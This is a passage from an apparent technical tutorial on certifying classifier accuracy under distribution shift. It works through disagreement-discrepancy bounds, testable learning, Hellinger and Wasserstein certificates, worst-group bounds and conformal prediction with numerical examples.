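For the proof, let f be the classifier that achieves λ. Whenever h mislabels an input from Q, either f mislabels it too or h and f disagree, so the error of h under Q is at most the error of f under Q plus their disagreement under Q. That disagreement exceeds their disagreement under P by at most half the divergence. They can disagree on an input from P only if one of them is wrong, so their disagreement under P is at most the sum of their errors under P.

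Suppose that the courier's old parcels range evenly from 0 to 1 kg. The scale reads 0.02 kg too low, so the classifier labels parcels heavy from 0.52 kg instead of 0.5 kg, and its error is 2%. At a new depot, the parcels range evenly from 0.4 to 0.8 kg. The rules with thresholds of 0.4 and 0.8 kg disagree on 40% of the old parcels and on all the new ones, so half the divergence is 60 percentage points. The rule with a threshold of 0.5 kg is always right, so λ is zero. The bound on the error is

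2% + 60% + 0% = 62%,

whereas the true error at the new depot is 5%.

Total variation distance would give the same 62% here. Half the divergence can never exceed this distance, because the inputs on which two classifiers disagree form an event, but it can be much smaller if H contains only simple rules. If every old parcel weighed an even number of grams and every new one an odd number, the total variation distance would be 1. Two thresholds would still disagree on almost the same share of both populations, so the divergence would be close to zero. The assumption that one threshold suits both populations justifies using the smaller value, since it rules out the possibility that all odd weights have unexpected labels.

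That assumption is contained in λ. If the new depot counts parcels as heavy only from 0.6 kg, the courier still has the same labelled old parcels and the same new weights, but no threshold is right in both places. The best one is 0.6 kg, which is wrong on 10% of the old parcels and none of the new ones, so λ is 10%. The classifier's true error at the depot is 20%. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, notes that one generally can't estimate λ without labels from Q. He also warns against reweighting the source data to resemble the target in order to lower the measurable part of the bound, because this can raise λ by any amount.

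For deep networks the bound is usually vacuous even if λ is zero, because H contains so many classifiers that some pair will probably disagree on nearly every target input and on hardly any source input. A faint trace left by a new camera in every image may be enough to bring half the divergence close to 100 points. The divergence is also hard to compute, because doing so requires a search over all pairs of classifiers. *Efficiently Certifiable Guarantees for Learning with Distribution Shift*, a poster by Stavropoulos, notes that even for linear classifiers, deciding whether the divergence is small is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm is fast in every case.

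### A critic in place of the true labels

A developer needs a bound for one particular classifier, not for every pair in H, and Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) use this to obtain a tighter bound, DIS², in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*. For the classifier h and any other classifier f, they define the disagreement discrepancy Δ(h, f) as the share of target inputs on which the two disagree minus the share of source inputs on which they do.

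Let y* be the rule that gives every input its correct label. An error of h is a disagreement with y*, so

error of h under Q = error of h under P + Δ(h, y*).

This identity follows directly from the definition and is of no use by itself, because nobody knows y* on the target inputs. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with h on source data and disagree with it on target data. They then assume that the critic c has at least as large a discrepancy as the truth:

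Δ(h, y*) ≤ Δ(h, c).

Replacing y* with c in the identity gives an upper bound that needs no target labels. The argument for the assumption is that the critic is trained to make h look as bad as possible, while the true labels are not chosen to do so. If y* is one of the possible critics and the search finds the best critic, the assumption must hold.

In the courier example, the best critic among the threshold rules has a threshold of 0.8 kg. It disagrees with the classifier on 70% of the new parcels and 28% of the old ones, so the bound is 2% + 42% = 44%, compared with 62% from the classical bound. Importance weighting would give exactly 5% here, but DIS² is meant for inputs such as images, whose weights are hard to estimate.

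The assumption can fail if the true labelling is more complicated than any critic. In an example from Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, source inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The classifier predicts class 0 above 0.7, but only inputs between 0.7 and 0.9 belong to that class. If all target inputs lie between 0.9 and 1 and keep their labels, the classifier's error rises from 10% to 100%. The best critic with a single threshold predicts class 1 everywhere. It disagrees with the classifier on all target inputs and 30% of source inputs, a discrepancy of 70 points. Adding the 10% source error gives a bound of 80%, which is too low. A critic with two thresholds could match the true labels and give the correct bound of 100%.

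DIS² also assumes that the same y* applies to both populations, which is a form of covariate shift. *ODD* (2025) gives a more general version, with an added term λ for when the correct labels follow different rules under P and Q. This term is zero if the rules are the same.

### The allowance for sampling

Rosenfeld and Garg's theorem adds an allowance for measuring everything on finite samples. With n source and m target examples that took no part in training the critic, and an accepted failure chance δ, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ if the assumption is true:

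error of h under Q ≤ measured source error + measured Δ(h, c) + √( (n + 4m)·ln(1/δ) / (2nm) ).

The last term comes from Hoeffding's inequality. The factor of 4 arises because a source example can move the total twice as far as a target example. A source example adds 1/n if the classifier is wrong and the critic agrees with it, and subtracts 1/n if the classifier is right and the critic disagrees. A target example adds either 0 or 1/m.

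For 5,000 source and 5,000 target examples at 99% confidence, the allowance is 4.8 percentage points. Suppose the classifier is wrong on 5% of the source examples, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of the source and 22% of the target examples. The bound on the error is then

5% + (22% − 2%) + 4.8% = 29.8%,

which certifies an accuracy of 70.2% if the assumption holds. With only 68 target examples, the size of the smallest collections that Rosenfeld and Garg tested, the allowance grows to 18.9 points and the certified accuracy falls to 56.1%. Unlimited target examples would reduce the allowance only to 4.3 points, because the uncertainty from the 5,000 source examples would remain.

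### A weak critic makes the bound too low

If training does not find the best critic, the discrepancy and the error bound come out too small, and the classifier looks better than it should. The sampling allowance does not cover this risk.

Training can't maximise disagreement directly, because two classifiers either agree on an input or they don't, and a small change in the critic usually has no effect. Rosenfeld and Garg use a smooth substitute. If h gives a target input the label k, the critic's loss is

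ln(1 + exp(s − s̄)) / ln 2,

where s is the critic's score for k and s̄ is the average of its scores for the other classes. The loss is at least 1 whenever the critic also chooses k, so a low average loss guarantees frequent disagreement. With this loss, the critics reached an average discrepancy of 33.2 points on held-out data. A loss from earlier work reached only 16.9 points, which would have lowered the average bound by about 16 points without making any classifier more accurate.

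Rosenfeld and Garg train several critics from different starting points and keep the one with the largest discrepancy. This makes a poor result less likely, but doesn't prove they have found the best critic. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) explains that the accuracy of the bound depends on this search. A consistent loss would justify the search in theory, because the critic with the lowest loss would approach the best critic as the data grow.

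### How DIS² compares with the estimators

Rosenfeld and Garg compared DIS² with four estimators that use the classifier's confidence. Their 11 image datasets included photographs and sketches of the same kinds of object, satellite images from different years, and tumour tissue from different hospitals. They counted a result as valid if the true error was no higher than the predicted error. The table gives the figures from the published version. It lists separately the networks that had gone through domain-adversarial training, which is meant to make the network's internal representations of source and target inputs indistinguishable.

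| Method | Validity rate, other networks (%) | Average gap (points) | Validity rate, domain-adversarial (%) | Average gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.0 | 10.9 | 3.3 | 10.9 |
| Difference of confidences | 16.7 | 10.6 | 1.7 | 10.8 |
| ATC | 28.9 | 6.7 | 13.3 | 8.5 |
| Optimal transport | 25.5 | 7.0 | 16.7 | 8.1 |
| DIS² on features | 100 | 28.1 | 100 | 19.2 |
| DIS² on logits | 98.9 | 14.9 | 75.0 | 9.5 |
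| DIS² on logits, no sampling allowance | 75.6 | 8.9 | 43.3 | 6.4 |

In the first version of the paper, the estimators' validity rates on the other networks were slightly higher, from 12% to 30%. An estimator is meant to match the true error, not exceed it, so 99% validity shouldn't be expected. But if the error estimates were too high as often as too low, about half would be valid. Rates of 10% to 29% mean that these estimators usually overestimated accuracy.

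DIS² avoids most of these overestimates by certifying an accuracy that is, on average, 14.9 points below the true one. A classifier that is 80% accurate on the new data would typically be certified at about 65%. The critic can use either the logits, which are the scores the network gives each class, or the features, the much longer list of numbers from which the network computes the logits. A critic that uses the features has more ways to disagree, so the bound is looser. When Rosenfeld and Garg kept only a small part of the variation in the features, the bounds became tighter but many were false.

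The 98.9% rate corresponds to one failure in 90 cases. Even if these cases had been independent, the exact binomial upper bound on the true failure rate would be 5.2% at 95% confidence. They were not independent, because several networks shared the same data. The rate also describes a collection of benchmarks, and a new hospital or camera may not resemble them.

Adding a fixed safety margin to an estimator is simpler than DIS² and can perform almost as well. Rosenfeld and Garg chose a margin for each estimator that made 95% of its results valid across all but one of the datasets, then tested it on the remaining one. Optimal transport with such a margin was valid in 94.4% of cases, with an average gap of 14.0 points, slightly tighter than DIS². But when it overestimated accuracy, it did so by 6.5 points on average, compared with 0.1 for DIS². The margin also has no justification beyond the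 datasets used to choose it, whereas DIS² rests on an assumption that a developer can examine.

That assumption helps explain the drop to 75% for domain-adversarial networks. A critic that agrees with the classifier on source data and disagrees on target data can also be used to tell the two populations apart. In the example with 2% and 22% disagreement, guessing "target" whenever the two disagree would be right for 98% of source inputs and 22% of target inputs, or 60% of an even mix. If training prevents any method of telling them apart from being right more than 55% of the time, no critic can have a discrepancy above 10 points, whatever the correct labels are. The bound is then small because training has limited the critic, and the true error may be much larger.

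With labels from Q, Rosenfeld and Garg could sometimes prove afterwards that the assumption had held. They looked only at cases with at least 500 target examples and accepted a failure chance of one in a million. For networks without domain-adversarial training, the proof succeeded in 55.7% of cases on features and 25.7% on logits, and was inconclusive in the rest. A developer who has no target labels can't run this check before deployment.

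### Tests that may refuse to certify

DIS² always returns a number, however strange the new inputs are. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, propose algorithms that may refuse. Such an algorithm receives labelled examples from P and unlabelled inputs from Q. It either rejects or accepts, and if it accepts it returns a classifier. In the simplest setting, one rule from a known class gives the correct labels in both populations, and the algorithm has to meet two conditions:

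- Soundness: the chance that it accepts and returns a classifier with an error above ε under Q is at most δ.
- Completeness: if the inputs have the same distribution under P and Q, it accepts with probability at least 1 − δ.

Without completeness, an algorithm could satisfy the definition by always rejecting. Soundness has to hold for every distribution Q of target inputs, but δ limits failures as a share of all runs, not of accepted runs. If δ is 5%, an algorithm that rejects 96% of samples from some Q could be wrong every time it accepts one.

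Testing directly whether the inputs have the same distribution in both populations requires a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of features. Klivans and colleagues instead test only for differences that could affect the classifier. Suppose that each input is a point in the plane and a straight line through the origin separates the classes. The training data fix the direction of this line to within one degree either way. All the lines that remain possible classify points the same way except in two narrow wedges, one on each side of the origin. If the source inputs are spread evenly in all directions, the wedges contain 4/360, or 1.1%, of them. The algorithm counts the target inputs in the wedges. It accepts if there are few, because the classifier must be right on all the others, and rejects if 30% are in the wedges. The courier who counted only parcels with readings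 outside 0.48 to 0.52 kg used the same principle.

The method doesn't work if the line is so far from the centre of the data that almost every training example has the same label, because the training data then give little information about where the line is. Instead, the algorithm can check that few target inputs lie far from the centre in any direction. Suppose the line is at least ten standard deviations from the centre, and the average squared distance from the centre in every direction is still one squared standard deviation under Q. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 1% of the target inputs can lie beyond the line, so a classifier that always predicts the common label is at least 99% accurate. To get an algorithm that is fast when ε is small, Klivans and colleagues also check averages of higher powers and products of the features.

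These guarantees cover halfspaces (classifiers with a single flat boundary, like the line above), intersections of halfspaces, decision trees and some logical formulas. They do not cover deep networks. They also require the source inputs to follow a known distribution, typically a normal distribution or random strings of plus and minus ones, and photographs follow neither.

Running time is another limit. For general halfspaces with d features, the time is d raised to a power proportional to log(1/ε), where ε is the tolerated error. If no halfspace fits the labels perfectly, the power grows roughly as 1/ε², so halving ε quadruples it. For convex sets, ordinary learning without any shift takes roughly 2 to the power √d steps, but Klivans and colleagues prove that a testable learner needs time exponential in d. With 100 features, and ignoring constants, that is about 10³⁰ steps instead of about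 a thousand.

### Testing a classifier that already exists

A hospital that buys a classifier wants to test it on its own patients without training a new one. *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2024) separates training from testing. The developer trains a classifier h on labelled source data, and the user then runs a test on unlabelled target inputs.

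The test checks the localised discrepancy, which is the largest increase from P to Q in the disagreement between h and any rule in a chosen neighbourhood of h. If the neighbourhood is the whole class H, the DIS² critic searches for the same quantity. The critic may miss the maximum, but Chandrasekaran and colleagues' test gives a proven upper bound on it. This bound is available only for suitable classes and source distributions.

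One version codes the two labels as +1 and −1. The share of inputs on which h and another rule f disagree is then

½·(1 − average of h(x)·f(x)).

Suppose every f in the class lies between two polynomials that are close together on the source data. Then the test can compare averages under P with those under Q instead of trying each f. These are the averages of h(x) multiplied by single features and by products of a few features. If they all match closely, and the two polynomials are also close on the target data, the disagreement between h and any f can be only slightly higher on the target data than on the source data.

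For intersections of halfspaces, the test only needs to check that few target inputs lie close to the boundary of h or very far from the centre. This check takes time polynomial in the number of features, the number of halfspaces and 1/ε, although training can still take much longer. The test also accepts many harmless shifts. The basic completeness condition requires acceptance only if P and Q have identical input distributions, which hardly ever happens in deployment. Chandrasekaran and colleagues' test must accept any Q whose inputs are neither too spread out nor too concentrated in any direction, even if they form several separate clusters.

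### Shift multiaccuracy

When no rule in H labels both populations perfectly, the error guarantee of Chandrasekaran and colleagues becomes λ + opt + ε, where opt is the lowest error any rule in H achieves under P. Klivans and colleagues proved that some dependence on λ is unavoidable, but Stavropoulos showed in 2026 that the dependence on opt can be avoided.

His measure, the shift multiaccuracy error of a classifier h, is the largest value over all rules f in H of

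(share of target inputs on which h and f disagree) − (error of f under P).

If this value is small, h agrees on the target inputs with every rule that fits the source labels well. We can measure both parts without target labels. The error of h under Q is at most its shift multiaccuracy error plus λ. To see why, let f be the rule that achieves λ. Under Q, the error of h is at most the error of f plus the disagreement between h and f. This disagreement is at most the error of f under P plus the shift multiaccuracy error.

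DIS² lowers a critic's discrepancy when the critic disagrees with the classifier on source data, whereas shift multiaccuracy lowers a rule's value when the rule disagrees with the true source labels. In the courier example, the rule with a threshold of 0.8 kg again gives the largest value. It disagrees with the classifier on 70% of the new parcels and mislabels 30% of the old ones, so the bound is 40% plus λ. For the same class of rules, this bound is at most the classifier's source error plus the largest discrepancy plus λ, which comes to 44% here.

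A developer can also use the measure as a training goal. Suppose the best rule in H is wrong on 5% of inputs in both populations, so that opt is 5% and λ is 10%. If the discrepancy between the populations is negligible, the earlier guarantee limits the error to about 15% and the new one to about 10%. Stavropoulos obtains the new guarantee by training a multiaccurate classifier with an existing method and then applying the test of Chandrasekaran and colleagues. The resulting classifier may assign some labels at random.

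The stronger guarantee is still subject to the computational limits. For halfspaces with normally distributed source inputs, the known algorithms still have a running time of d raised to a power of roughly 1/ε². Stavropoulos proves that this power must grow at least in proportion to 1/ε for any algorithm that uses the data only through approximate averages, a broad group including the usual methods for training neural networks.

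The bound still contains λ. The calculation of the shift multiaccuracy error uses no labels from the new depot, so the error stays at 40% even if that depot counts only parcels of 0.6 kg or more as heavy.

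## What if only the size of the shift is known?

Bounding error with unlabelled data requires inputs from the target distribution Q, and developers often have none before the classifier goes into use. A guarantee made at that stage has to cover every population the classifier might be used on. The developers choose a measure of distance, assume that Q will lie within some distance ρ (the radius) of the source distribution P, and compute the lowest accuracy the classifier could have under any such Q. This general approach is called distributional robustness.

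The total variation inequality gives a certificate from the size of the shift alone. If the total variation distance between the old and new data distributions is at most 0.1, accuracy falls by at most ten percentage points. Other distances can give tighter guarantees, depending on how the data change.

### A certificate for black boxes

Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, use the Hellinger distance. If p(z) and q(z) are the densities of an example z, meaning an input with its label, the distance is

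H(P, Q) = √( ½ ∫ (√p(z) − √q(z))² dz ).

It is 0 if the populations are identical and 1 if they have no examples in common. The certificate needs only the mean m and the variance v of the classifier's loss under P, and an upper limit M on the loss. It requires no smoothness and no access to the inside of the model. For every Q within distance ρ of P,

average loss under Q ≤ m + 2C√v + ρ²(2 − ρ²)·[M − m − v/(M − m)],

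where C = (1 − ρ²)·√(ρ²(2 − ρ²)). For a classifier with error e under P, the mean is e, the variance is e(1 − e) and M is 1, so the bound becomes

error under Q ≤ e + 2C√(e(1 − e)) + ρ²(2 − ρ²)(1 − 2e).

This holds as long as ρ² is at most 1 − √e. At that limit the bound reaches 100%.

The proof treats each population as an arrow of length 1 whose coordinates are the square roots of its probabilities. The cosine of the angle between two such arrows is 1 − H². Sorting all examples into "right" and "wrong" cannot increase the distance between the populations, so two dimensions are enough to bound the error. P then becomes an arrow in the plane with coordinates √(1 − e) and √e. A shift of size ρ can turn this arrow towards "wrong" by at most the angle whose cosine is 1 − ρ², and the formula gives the error after the full turn. Some population within the radius has exactly this error, with all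 wrongly labelled examples more common by the same factor, so nobody can improve the bound without further information.

In the road example, the share of night photographs rises from 10% to 50%, so

1 − H² = √(0.9 × 0.5) + √(0.1 × 0.5) = 0.894,

and the distance is 0.325. The classifier's error on the developers' mix is 4.8%. At this radius C is 0.4 and ρ²(2 − ρ²) is 0.2, so the error at the customer's site is at most

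4.8% + 0.8 × 21.4% + 0.2 × 90.4% = 40%.

The Hellinger distance gives a guaranteed accuracy of 60%, compared with 55.2% from total variation. The true accuracy is 84%. In other cases, total variation can give the better bound. For example, when 3% of the new images show electric scooters, the Hellinger distance is 0.123 and gives a guarantee of 85.2%, compared with 92.2% from total variation.

The formula increases with e, so the developers can substitute for e the exact binomial upper bound of 6.3% from their 1,000 test images. Accuracy at the customer's site is then at least 56.8%, with 95% confidence. For losses in general, Weber and colleagues combine Hoeffding's inequality for the mean with a separate bound on the variance, which guarantees only about 50% here. Their combined formula, as printed, also seems to omit part of the allowance for sampling error in the mean, since at a radius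 of zero it returns the observed test loss unchanged.

### How far the guarantee reaches

The table applies the error formula to the road classifier and to a less accurate one, without any allowance for sampling.

| Radius (Hellinger distance) | Guaranteed accuracy if 95.2% on P | Guaranteed accuracy if 85% on P |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 91.7% | 79.6% |
| 0.1 | 87.4% | 73.6% |
| 0.2 | 76.6% | 60.3% |
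| 0.3 | 63.5% | 46.0% |
| 0.5 | 34.4% | 19.0% |

Increasing the share of night photographs from 10% to 20% shifts the data by a distance of about 0.1. The road classifier's true accuracy would then be 92.4%, five points above the guarantee.

Weber and colleagues computed certificates that hold with 99% confidence for EfficientNet-B7, a large image network, on ImageNet. They plot these against the radius and call them the first non-vacuous guarantees at this scale. EfficientNet-B7 classifies about 84% of ImageNet's test images correctly, so the last column of the table shows roughly how large such guarantees are. But the formula gives a non-vacuous bound for any reasonably accurate classifier if the radius is small enough, so the result matters in practice only if real shifts are small enough for the bound to be useful.

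The team tested the certificate on 100,000 random changes in class frequencies for CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and Yelp (reviews), some of which included classes the classifier had never seen. The bounds held, but there was a clear gap between them and the true error. Part of the gap arises because a radius chosen for label shift also covers every other change of the same size.

The bound was much tighter in an experiment with coloured digits. In the training data, the digits 0 to 4 were green and 5 to 9 were red, and a second collection had the colours reversed. The network learned to classify the digits by colour. If a fraction of the new digits has reversed colours, the formula gives that fraction as the maximum error rate, which is exactly the error rate of a classifier that relies entirely on colour.

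Small changes to every input are a problem for the Hellinger distance. In a comparison with Wasserstein certificates, Weber and colleagues moved normally distributed data by a fixed vector δ, for which

H = √( 1 − exp(−‖δ‖²/8) )

if every feature has a standard deviation of 1. The Wasserstein certificates became looser as the network grew, while the Hellinger certificate hardly changed. But this comparison used only two features. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. If these were independent and normally distributed, and a new camera raised each by a tenth of a standard deviation, the distance would be 0.989 and the certificate would be vacuous.

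### Randomising the input

Kumar and colleagues designed their certificate for changes like the new camera, which alter the appearance of each image but not its label. It extends the guarantee for a smoothed classifier, which adds random noise to each input, from pairs of inputs to whole populations. If ψ(d) is an upper limit on the total variation distance between the noisy versions of two inputs that are a distance d apart, and W is the Wasserstein distance between the populations, their theorem states that

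|accuracy under Q − accuracy under P| ≤ ψ(W).

The function ψ must be concave, meaning that each extra unit of distance raises the limit by no more than the previous unit did. The proof pairs each old input with a new one so that the average distance is as small as possible. Accuracy within a pair differs by at most ψ of the distance between them. Because ψ is concave, the average of these limits is at most ψ of the average distance. Some images can therefore change a lot, as long as others change little. For example, the 8-point limit for the courier's noisy scale still holds if 0.02 kg is only the average change over all parcels.

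For images, the noise can act on a property such as colour instead of on individual pixels. A colour shift multiplies the red, green and blue values by 2 to the powers θ_R, θ_G and θ_B, then rescales the image so that its brightest value is 1. The distance between two versions of an image is the length of the vector θ for the shift between them, so doubling only the red values gives a distance of 1. Applying two colour shifts in a row is the same as applying one shift with their parameters added together, so random noise in θ can hide a real shift in θ.

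With normally distributed noise of standard deviation 10, a shift of distance 1 lowers accuracy by at most 4 percentage points. This noise changes the images drastically. The random factors for two colours typically differ by a factor of several hundred, so usually only one of the three colours remains visible after the rescaling.

Kumar and colleagues also test the extreme case of this, in which they keep one randomly chosen colour channel, stretch it to full brightness and set the other two to zero. A colour shift then doesn't change the image the network receives, so ψ is zero, and the certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 87.1% for colour shifts of any size. For hue, they rotate all the colours of an image around the colour wheel by a random angle. Every angle is equally likely, so a hue shift in the data again makes no difference, and the certified accuracy is 87.9%. For brightness and saturation,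 they draw both parameters uniformly from 0 to a, and a shift of distance d lowers accuracy by at most d/a. With a = 12, doubling the average brightness lowers accuracy by at most 8.3 points.

The certificates apply only to the randomised classifier, so a developer has to deploy that version, which may give the same photograph different labels on different runs. Randomising also lowers ordinary accuracy. The network was a ResNet-110, a design that usually gets about 93% of the CIFAR-10 test images right, so a certified 87% to 88% is five or six points lower even when the data do not change. Kumar and colleagues report that accuracy fell substantially in another experiment, with noise on the pixels.

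The calculation took about 25 seconds with 100,000 samples at 99.9% confidence. It is fast because each input needs only one noisy version. In tests with random shifts, the certified accuracy was often higher than the measured accuracy of an ordinary network.

All this requires every new image to be a shifted version of an old one. No setting of the brightness parameters turns a day photograph into a night one, because at night headlights are on and shadows have moved. The distance between the two is therefore infinite. Kumar and colleagues say their fixed distances may not suit more complicated changes, and they leave changes in weather, facial expressions and user preferences to future research.

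### The worst group of a given size

A developer can also do without a geometric distance and ask how low the accuracy could be in any group that makes up at least a share β of the source data. The bound is simple. Wrongly labelled examples make up a share e of the source. Even if all of them belong to the group, they make up at most e/β of it, so

error in the group ≤ e/β.

Each kind of example can be at most 1/β times as common in such a group as in the source. Any population within this limit can also be formed from the source as a group with share β, if the group may include a random part of the examples of each kind. The bound therefore certifies accuracy under shifts in which no kind of example becomes more than 1/β times as common.

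At the customer's site, night photographs are five times as common as in the developers' mix. All the developers' night photographs, which are 10% of their total, and an equal number of their day photographs form a group with the customer's mix. This group makes up 20% of the developers' photographs, so its error is at most 4.8%/0.2 = 24%, and the guaranteed accuracy is 76%. The Hellinger distance gave a guarantee of 60% for the same shift.

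The bound is still 8 points too low because it allows the group to consist mainly of the classifier's mistakes. If the developers know that only the mix of day and night will change, they can look for the worst mix instead. For a share β of at least 10%, the worst group includes all the night photographs, and its accuracy is 98 − 2.8/β percent. A smaller group can consist entirely of night photographs.

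| Smallest share β | Worst group of any kind | Worst mix of day and night |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.4% | 92.4% |
| 20% | 76% | 84% |
| 10% | 52% | 70% |
| 5% | 4% | 70% |

The second column requires only the overall error, while the third requires the accuracy for each condition and the assumption that photographs of each kind stay the same. Groups defined by any property of the input fall between these extremes. The worst such group contains the inputs on which the classifier is most often wrong. Finding it requires estimating the accuracy at each input, which is hard for images for the same reasons that estimating importance weights is hard.

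Kang, Li and colleagues, in *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition*, bring known groups into the Hellinger certificate. They want to bound a model's loss on populations in which each outcome is equally common in every demographic group. They divide the data by a protected attribute, such as sex, and by label. If group i makes up a share pᵢ of P and qᵢ of Q, and the examples within it shift by a distance Hᵢ, then

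1 − H² = Σᵢ √(pᵢqᵢ)·(1 − Hᵢ²).

The developer can now set separate limits on how much each group's share changes and how much the groups themselves change. If only the shares change, the road example has an exact solution. Within a radius of 0.325, the share of night photographs can rise from 10% to at most 50%, so the guaranteed accuracy equals the true accuracy of 84%. On six datasets, Kang and colleagues found their certificates tight when only the group shares changed. If photographs within each group may change too, and only the total distance is limited, dividing the data into groups does not help by itself, because the worst population can again contain more of the classifier's mistakes.

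Knowing the groups can also change which classifier looks safer. The rival road classifier has a worse Hellinger bound and a worse e/β than the original at every radius, because both bounds depend only on the overall error on the developers' mix. But when the groups are known to be day and night, the worst mix with a share of 20% is the customer's mix, and the rival is more accurate on that mix.

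### Nobody knows the radius

The radius is a claim about how far future data will shift. If the developers declare a radius of 0.1 and the real shift is 0.3, the certificate guarantees nothing about the classifier's accuracy, and the error will not show up in the calculation.

A developer can estimate the radius from past shifts. Suppose the developer has measured the distance from P to each of 19 earlier sites and has no reason to think that the next site is special. Each of the 20 sites is then equally likely to be the farthest from P, so the chance that the new site lies beyond the largest measured distance is at most 5%. This risk is in addition to the 5% allowed for the test sample. The argument fails if something sets the new site apart, such as a new kind of camera or the first customer in a country with snow.

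Measuring even the past distances is difficult. Weber and colleagues say that estimating the Hellinger distance from data is largely an open problem. Two finite collections of photographs have no picture in common, so the distance between the raw samples is always 1. Developers can instead compare simple summaries, such as the share of night photographs, but the distance between summaries is never larger than the true distance and may be smaller. The figure of 0.325 for the customer's site is correct only if nothing except the mix of day and night has changed.

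The distance used by Weber and colleagues also includes the labels, so measuring it without assuming covariate shift or label shift requires labelled data from the earlier sites. A developer with such data hardly needs a radius, because the lowest accuracy among the 19 earlier sites can serve as a floor. By the same argument as before, the new site's accuracy has at most a 5% chance of falling below that floor, apart from errors in measuring the sites' accuracies. The floor reflects shifts that have occurred, whereas a certificate with a radius must allow for the most harmful shift of the same size.

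Developers can also report the largest radius within which the classifier still meets a target accuracy. For a target of 90%, the road classifier's true error of 4.8% gives a radius of 0.071 in Hellinger distance. The upper bound of 6.3% on the error, calculated from the 1,000 test images, gives a radius of 0.048. The developers then make no claim about the future, and the customer has to judge whether the new site lies within the radius.

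Few customers could say whether a shift of 0.048 is large. The bound for groups is easier to understand. With an error of at most 6.3% and a target of 10%, the guarantee holds as long as no kind of photograph becomes more than 1.59 times as common as in the test. Night photographs, for example, could make up at most 15.9% of the new data, so a customer who expects half of the photographs to be taken at night can immediately see that the guarantee does not apply. But the limit covers every kind of photograph, including kinds nobody has thought of, and a class that was missing from the test exceeds any such limit if it appears in the new data.

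A reported radius is also conservative. The road classifier's accuracy stays above 90% until the share of night photographs reaches 28.6%, so a customer who rejected it at 20% would do so even though it meets the target.

### Checkable assumptions

Gokavarapu and colleagues aimed in 2026 for a certificate in which every quantity can be observed from data or computed from the model. Their Wasserstein bound for covariate shift adds ρ·L_ℓ·L_f to the loss under P, where L_ℓ and L_f are the Lipschitz constants of the loss and the model.

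Two of these three numbers can be checked. L_ℓ follows from the formula of the loss. Verification software can calculate an upper limit on L_f from a network's weights, in a time roughly proportional to the number of weights. This limit may be far above the true value, but calculating L_f exactly can take a time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. For models that add up one function per feature, Gokavarapu and colleagues show that the sum of the functions' steepest slopes is a valid upper limit on L_f, if distance is measured by adding up the changes in the features.

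The developer must supply the radius ρ, either by choosing a value or by using an upper confidence bound from target inputs. The paper does not provide such a bound. Its worked example has one feature and a model f(x) = wx + b. Sorting the old and the new inputs and pairing them in order gives the exact distance between the two samples. If that distance is 0.02 and w is 5, the loss is certified to increase by at most 0.1. Gokavarapu and colleagues acknowledge that this result covers only the two samples and that a guarantee for the populations needs a further step.

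Unlabelled inputs cannot confirm covariate shift either. Closing the gap in the proof, which ignores that labels can differ between nearby inputs, takes yet another assumption. A valid version for a loss between 0 and 1 would add

ρ·(L_ℓ·L_f + L_y),

where L_y limits how fast the probabilities of the labels change with the input. For parcels that become "heavy" at exactly 0.5 kg, no finite L_y exists. Where one does exist, it describes the world rather than the network, so no software can compute it from the weights.

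## Does it help to abstain or to give several answers?

The guarantees so far are for a classifier that gives every input exactly one label. A classifier that may list several labels or decline to answer can make fewer mistakes because it commits to a single label less often. Its output is also less useful, so a guarantee about its errors means little without the length of its lists or the share of inputs it answers.

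### Building a list of labels

Conformal prediction turns a classifier's probabilities into a prediction set, a list that contains the correct label with a chosen probability. The common version, split conformal prediction, uses n labelled calibration examples that played no part in training. Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, give the steps:

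1. For each calibration example, compute a score that is high when the correct label looks unlikely to the classifier. A simple choice is one minus the probability of that label.
2. Choose an acceptable failure rate α, sort the scores, and take the one at rank (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. This score is the threshold.
3. For a new input, list every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

Suppose nine road photographs have scores 0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.90, and α is 20%. The rank is 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth score, 0.60, and the list contains every label with a probability of at least 40%. A photograph with 55% for car, 42% for truck and 3% for bicycle gets the list "car, truck". One with 97% for truck gets "truck" alone, and one with 38%, 35% and 27% gets an empty list.

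If the new photograph comes from the same population as the other nine, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined order. The list misses the correct label only if the score takes the ninth or tenth place, which has a probability of 20%. Coverage is therefore at least 80%, however bad the classifier is.

The 80% coverage is an average over possible calibration samples. With only nine photographs, about 7% of samples give a threshold whose true coverage is below 60%. A developer who needs to state a confidence level for the coverage can test the finished lists on a separate labelled sample. Each list either contains the correct label or doesn't, so the exact binomial method applies.

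### High coverage from a poor classifier

A program that returns every label for every input has 100% coverage but gives the user no information. Coverage also doesn't show which inputs the model gets wrong. Zhou and colleagues describe a model that has memorised 90% of a population. It reaches 90% coverage by getting all of those inputs right and all the others wrong.

Coverage does give a lower bound on accuracy when most lists have only one label. With the score used above, that label is always the classifier's first choice. If coverage is 90% and 70% of inputs get a single label, at most 10% of all inputs have a list that omits the correct label, so the classifier must be right on at least 60% of all inputs. If every list has two labels, coverage alone gives no lower bound on accuracy.

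### Repairing coverage after a shift

Coverage depends on the population, just as accuracy does. Suppose the lists contain the correct label for 97% of day photographs and 77% of night photographs. Coverage is then 95% on the developers' data, where 10% of the photographs are taken at night, but 87% at the customer's site, where half are.

Importance weights can correct the threshold under covariate shift, a method Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019. Suppose the two highest scores among the nine photographs, 0.60 and 0.90, belong to night photographs. If the share of night photographs rises from 20% to 50%, each night photograph gets a weight of 2.5 and each day photograph gets 0.625. The new photograph also gets a weight, and the method treats its score as infinite. The threshold is the score at which the accumulated weight reaches 80% of the total.

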